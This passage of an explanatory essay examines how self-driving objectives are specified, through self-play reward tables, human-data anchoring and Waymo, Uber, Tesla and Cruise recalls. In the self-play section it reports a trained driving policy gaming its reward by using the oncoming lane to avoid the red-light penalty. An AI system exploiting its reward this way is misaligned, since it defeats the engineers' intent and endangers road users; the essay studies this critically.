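Huang and colleagues also removed the collision penalties to test whether the models' judgements were enough. DriveVLM-RL hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists 476 times during training, compared with 608 times for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene. The judgements evidently helped but were a poor substitute for the penalty.

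### GigaFlow's hand-written reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the need for human data. It describes a driving policy trained without any human driving data, through self-play in a simulator called GigaFlow. In self-play, the same policy controls every road user, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, for less than $5 per million km.

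The reward has nine terms, one of which has two parts:

| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reward for reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | Penalty, plus 0.1 points per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalty for each acceleration or jerk limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane, alignment | Penalty for facing against the lane direction, small reward for facing along it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
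| Lane, centring | Reward for staying near a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Velocity | Small reward for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 |
| Reverse | Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Stop line | Penalty for crossing at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time step | Tiny penalty while moving | 0.000025 |

Where the table gives a range, each simulated road user gets a random weight. The policy receives its own weights but not those of other road users, so it has to handle both cautious and reckless drivers. Engineers can later choose a driving style by setting the weights. The reward is short but includes several shaping terms, such as the one for centring.

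The reward also tolerates a surprising amount of risk. Suppose a trip has three waypoints and a destination, worth 4 points in total, and ignore the small terms. With the strictest collision weight, a crash at 10 m/s loses 4 points, so a car that crashes after two waypoints ends with −2. If one trip in three succeeds and the others end in this crash, setting out has the same expected return as staying parked. The trained policy was far safer than that, because avoiding a crash earned more and usually meant giving up little progress. The indifference point of Knox and colleagues therefore measures how much risk a reward would tolerate, not how often a well-trained car will crash.

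GigaFlow's policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In a separate long test, it averaged 17.5 years of driving, or 3 million km, between incidents. This figure is not comparable with American drivers' average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because every other car in the test was a copy of the same policy with its weights set for safety, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements. The policy also received the positions of nearby road users directly rather than from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned through self-play can transfer to real camera data after a modest adjustment to perception.

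Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to adjust the simulator. They limited red lights in training to ten seconds because discounting lowers the value of rewards delayed by a long wait. If the rewards ahead of a car are worth 3 points, waiting ten seconds reduces their value by about 0.1 points with GigaFlow's settings. Waiting three minutes reduces it by about 1.35, more than the largest penalty for running the light. The trained policy did wait at longer lights in the benchmarks, although driving through some of them would have scored higher under the written reward.

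Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and had much less practice. On one CARLA benchmark they scored about 30 out of 100, compared with GigaFlow's 93. In 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to go round the stop line.

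The policy also did not learn who should give way. When cars met at a junction with a stop line on the side road, the car on the main road yielded 59 per cent of the time. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for only 39 per cent of waiting pedestrians. Its reward penalised collisions but had no term for yielding, and the researchers had not found a general way to tell whether a car had yielded at a stop line. They suggest adding more reward terms or using human data.

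### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) argues that pure self-play can produce effective driving conventions that are incompatible with people. If every car runs the same policy, the cars can learn to rush through narrow gaps and rely on each other to react in the right way, but a human driver may not react that way.

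Their reward is even simpler than GigaFlow's: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first train a small policy, called the anchor, to imitate recorded driving. Self-play then trains a new policy with an extra penalty for differing from the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{anchor} \,\|\, \text{policy})\big]$$

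Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, whose first part favours higher reward. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If the anchor brakes with probability 0.9, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is only 0.04 for a policy that brakes with probability 0.8, but 1.76 for one that brakes with probability 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this difference counts.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated their original movements.

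| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation model without self-play | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The overall success rate barely changed, partly because the car left the road more often, but the remaining collisions were much less severe. The share of collisions above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent, and their number fell from about 50 to about one. The car also took longer to finish a scene, 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8.

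This is good evidence that a little human data can make up for a very sparse reward. Cornelisse and colleagues did not add the data to GigaFlow's longer reward, so their result does not show that it would improve GigaFlow's policy. The recorded road users could not react to the car, so the test measures whether the car fits in with what people did, not how they would respond to it. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7 per cent to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

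*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method with an imitation penalty for tying the policy to recorded behaviour and limiting what self-play can discover. A strong penalty could prevent a car from driving better than people do. But in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the trained policies did much better than their anchors, so the penalty left them room to improve.

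### Bad habits and missing crashes

Ordinary drivers often break the rules that engineers want a car to follow. In the German recordings described earlier, many drivers broke the speed rule or rolled through stop signs. An algorithm that assumes these drivers are nearly optimal will infer that speeding and rolling stops are acceptable. An anchor trained on their driving would penalise a policy for stopping fully at every stop sign.

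Engineers could discard the drives that break a rule, but they would still have to write the rules, and in the German highway recordings they would lose most of the data. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the paths of the vehicle that recorded the data, not those of the surrounding traffic. If that vehicle's drivers were more careful than average, thirty minutes of data from ordinary traffic might be less helpful.

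Crashes present the opposite problem, because recordings contain so few of them. Thirty minutes of driving at 30 km/h covers 15 km, and at the average American rate, the chance of a police-reported crash over that distance is about one in 55,000. The policy learned to avoid crashes mainly from the written penalty and the many collisions it had in simulation, while the human data influenced how it drove among other people.

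Ratings can fill some of this gap, since an expert can give a low score to a trajectory that would have ended in a crash. But the expert needs to know how the company views a rolling stop on an empty street. If the company specifies this in the rating instructions, it has again written part of the objective by hand.

Recordings of drivers passing double-parked vans would show how long they wait for oncoming traffic and how far they edge out to see. The recordings would be much less useful for choosing a safe speed past the area hidden by the van. On almost every recorded pass, no child would have stepped out, so drivers going too fast to stop would look as successful as careful ones.

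## What failures on public roads reveal about specifications

Companies rarely publish their driving objectives, but a manufacturer that recalls cars in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a self-driving car the remedy is usually new software, and the report sometimes shows which of two considerations the old software put first. The company writes the explanation itself, and it rarely runs to more than a few paragraphs, so any judgement about whether the specification was at fault, or which method would have helped, is mostly inference.

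### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

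Waymo explained the cause on 10 December, when it recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software not to impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and set off again to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

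Prediction and specification both seem to have failed. A bus that is letting children off isn't trying to move, so the prediction was wrong. The objective also allowed the duty to keep out of the bus's way to override the duty to stay put. That weakness was probably older than the August release, since the feature already existed and better predictions had kept the two duties from conflicting.

After the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying stopped for the bus. A rulebook could have expressed this priority from the start. If engineers rank every pair of rules, they don't have to foresee each conflict, but they still have to choose the right order. An engineer thinking mainly of ambulances could easily have put the rule about priority vehicles near the top.

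A temporal-logic rule could express the same requirement:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stopped for bus} \Rightarrow (\text{stationary}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{bus signals off})\big)$$

$\mathbf{U}$ means "until". A safety filter that enforced this formula would have kept the car stopped whatever the planner predicted, as long as the software recognised the signals. Waymo has described an onboard layer that checks trajectories against traffic laws, but it did not explain in the recall report why that layer allowed these cars to proceed.

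### Passes that continued after the fix

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. A week later, an NHTSA official asked the company about 19 passes that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is only weak reassurance, because a citation requires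 someone to record the car passing the school bus and the police to act on it.

The majority is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, whereas nearly a year has passed since, including perhaps 38 weeks of school. If there had been ten passes a week before the fix and three a week afterwards, and NHTSA had counted throughout, it would have found 90 before and 114 after, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. The later incidents do suggest that the priority conflict was not the only cause, or that the update did not fully remove it.

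At least one later pass happened differently, with a remote worker involved. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. The account is preliminary, dates from March 2026 and leaves the probable cause open.

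The software's uncertainty about what it was seeing was a limit of perception, and the remote worker made a mistake. But somebody had also decided that one remote answer was enough to release the car. Waiting for the bus would have done little harm, since the car was empty, while a wrong release could put a child at risk. The specification could have required a second opinion, or camera evidence that the arms had folded. To judge whether that was worth the delay, engineers would have needed to know how often remote workers get such questions wrong.

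Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so an objective learned from that morning's traffic would have favoured passing.

### Closed freeway lanes

In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

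In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It said only that the Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closures, which suggests perception errors. For the Bay Area it again gave both causes with "and/or", so the record doesn't show how many of the seven cars recognised the closure and entered anyway. The remedy addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one.

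Traffic cones mark a lane as closed without physically blocking it. They stand several metres apart, so a planner that looks for free space will find plenty between them. The rule "stay out of closed lanes" is easy to write as a formula, but the car also needs an accurate predicate for "closed", and a map made before the roadworks began won't supply it.

Ranking the rules is harder here than with the school bus. A car clearly shouldn't enter a closed lane to avoid a piece of cardboard, but it may be right to enter an empty one to avoid a stopped lorry, unless there are workers on foot behind the cones. Ranking either "avoid hazards" or "stay out of closed lanes" above the other gets some of these cases wrong. A rulebook would do better with a measure of likely injury above both, and that measure would have to include workers the car can't see yet. Engineers could have anticipated all of this,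 because roadworks are common.

By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software, but the problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three seem to involve the cars that drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

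California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where workers were present. The department said the ban would last until Waymo demonstrated effective corrective action. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

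The company then issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy, and the cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. This blunt restriction works as a specification without anyone having to decide how a closed lane ranks against other hazards, but the company will face that question again when the cars return to freeways.

Waymo had taken a similar course with flooded roads in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on the service and update the maps. Of the Waymo recalls described here, this one comes closest to a pure specification gap, because the car detected the water and then responded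 too weakly. Perception may still have contributed if the software misjudged the depth.

A rule to stop before water of unknown depth would have expressed the requirement. But a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, and shallow puddles are far more common than floods, so engineers would also have needed to specify how sure the car must be that the water is shallow before driving through it.

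### Hand signals and a rolling roadblock

Waymo filed a recall for manual traffic control at the same time as the November freeway recall. The Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面, 2026), in a report on the 4,488 recalled cars, cites NHTSA's notice that a car might stop correctly for an officer's hand signals and then fail to stay stopped. The notice covers software older than an update of 17 September 2026, so Waymo had repaired the fault before it filed.

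As with the school buses, the car stopped when it should have but left too early. The published descriptions do not explain why. The software may have lost track of the officer, which would be a perception error, or it may have gone back to obeying the green light once the car had stopped, which would be a specification gap.

Temporal logic could state the requirement as "stay stopped until the officer releases you". But an officer may walk away without waving anyone through, and a car that followed the rule literally would then never leave. The rule needs to specify when an instruction lapses and who may give one. Hogan raises the second question in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, with the example of someone who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light.

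Hogan also discusses the other incident behind California's ban. The highway patrol sometimes slows a whole freeway by zigzagging across the lanes with its lights on, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. In November, a Waymo car tried to get past one and, by Rivers's account, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Most drivers stay behind even though no posted sign requires it.

This is probably a specification gap, though an outsider cannot rule out that the software never recognised the patrol cars as police vehicles. Learning from people has an advantage over writing rules here, because recordings of human drivers at traffic breaks would show them staying back, and nobody would have to define a traffic break first. But there may not be many such recordings, and an engineer would need to know that the manoeuvre existed to collect more.

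### A child behind a double-parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in a situation much like the one with the van. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported minor injuries.

Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted very well. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the car. A careful driver who noticed the school, the children and the double-parked cars might have approached more slowly.

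With the half-second reaction and 6 m/s² of braking assumed for the van, a car at 17 mph (27 km/h) needs almost 9 metres to stop. With the same numbers, the early RSS rule for hidden children would allow only 13 km/h at a sideways distance of 3 metres. The real distance and braking may have been different, so this doesn't prove that the car was too fast. The disagreement is over how fast a car should pass a hidden area. The car could have perceived everything visible without error and still have followed an objective that allowed too much speed there. Waymo has not published the numbers needed to tell whether it did.

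A visibility rule or a safety envelope can express the caution that may have been missing, once someone has set its limits for streets near a school.

### Uber, Tesla and Cruise

The most serious early failure occurred on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, discarding the record of her earlier movement each time. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

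The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms had made the cars brake for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gently. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer, Volvo, had built in.

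The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Both the software's perception and its specification were at fault. A collision rule graded by impact energy, as Censi and colleagues recommend for rulebooks, would have favoured hard braking even when it was too late to avoid the crash. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² with 1.2 seconds to go would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Before enabling such a rule, engineers would have needed to know how often false alarms would make the car brake hard in traffic, the problem Uber had been trying to avoid.

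In early 2022, Tesla issued a recall over a feature of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature was active only if the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby and some other conditions held. Nearly 54,000 cars had the software, and the recall involved no perception error. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to switch the feature off.

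The engineers intended the car to make these rolling stops, even though rolling stops are illegal. The German stop-sign formula discussed earlier would have flagged every one of them. The law is explicit, so nobody would have had to foresee anything unusual, but a formal rule doesn't help if the company has decided not to apply it.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a more complicated failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran into her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise later lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator.

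Misclassifying the impact was a perception error, but the rule also failed to make the car check that nobody was underneath before pulling over. A better rule would keep the car still after any impact that might have involved a person, until someone had established where that person was. A shield could enforce this by blocking all movement. The engineers would have had to foresee a person lying where the car's sensors could hardly see, which is a realistic possibility after a collision with a pedestrian. RSS would not have helped much once somebody was already beneath the car.

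### How the fleet compares with human drivers

Waymo's crash figures look excellent. The company says its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer that cause serious injury and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's chief safety officer gave a similar figure, "12 times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By September 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, as Rivers notes.

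In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. They counted the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA and divided them by the miles driven. They estimated the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas, and adjusted it for unreported injuries. Serious-injury crashes were 85 per cent less frequent for Waymo.

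The direction of this result is hard to doubt, because outsiders can look up the crash reports and only an enormous error in the human benchmark could explain a gap that large. The exact percentages are less certain. The human benchmark is the average driver in the average car, which is a lower standard than a careful and competent driver in a new car. The 2025 study also covered ordinary streets but not freeways, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways, where California has now barred them.

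Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, well below the rate that the Mobileye researchers assumed in 2017. At the actual rate, 200 million miles would bring two or three deaths on average, but a fleet only as safe as average would still have about a 9 per cent chance of having none.

More importantly for specifications, a crash rate counts only crashes. The school bus passes in the first recall led to no collisions, and Waymo reported none from the closed-lane incidents, so these failures don't affect the comparison. Averaging over all miles can also make a frequent error look rare. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, its cars drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which the 12 school bus citations occurred, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. But almost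 none of those miles were beside a stopped school bus, and the error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Several did so in Austin that January morning. But each driver's mistake is separate, and a driver who gets a ticket may change. Waymo listed the defect as present in all 3,067 recalled vehicles, so any of them could make the same mistake until it got new software.
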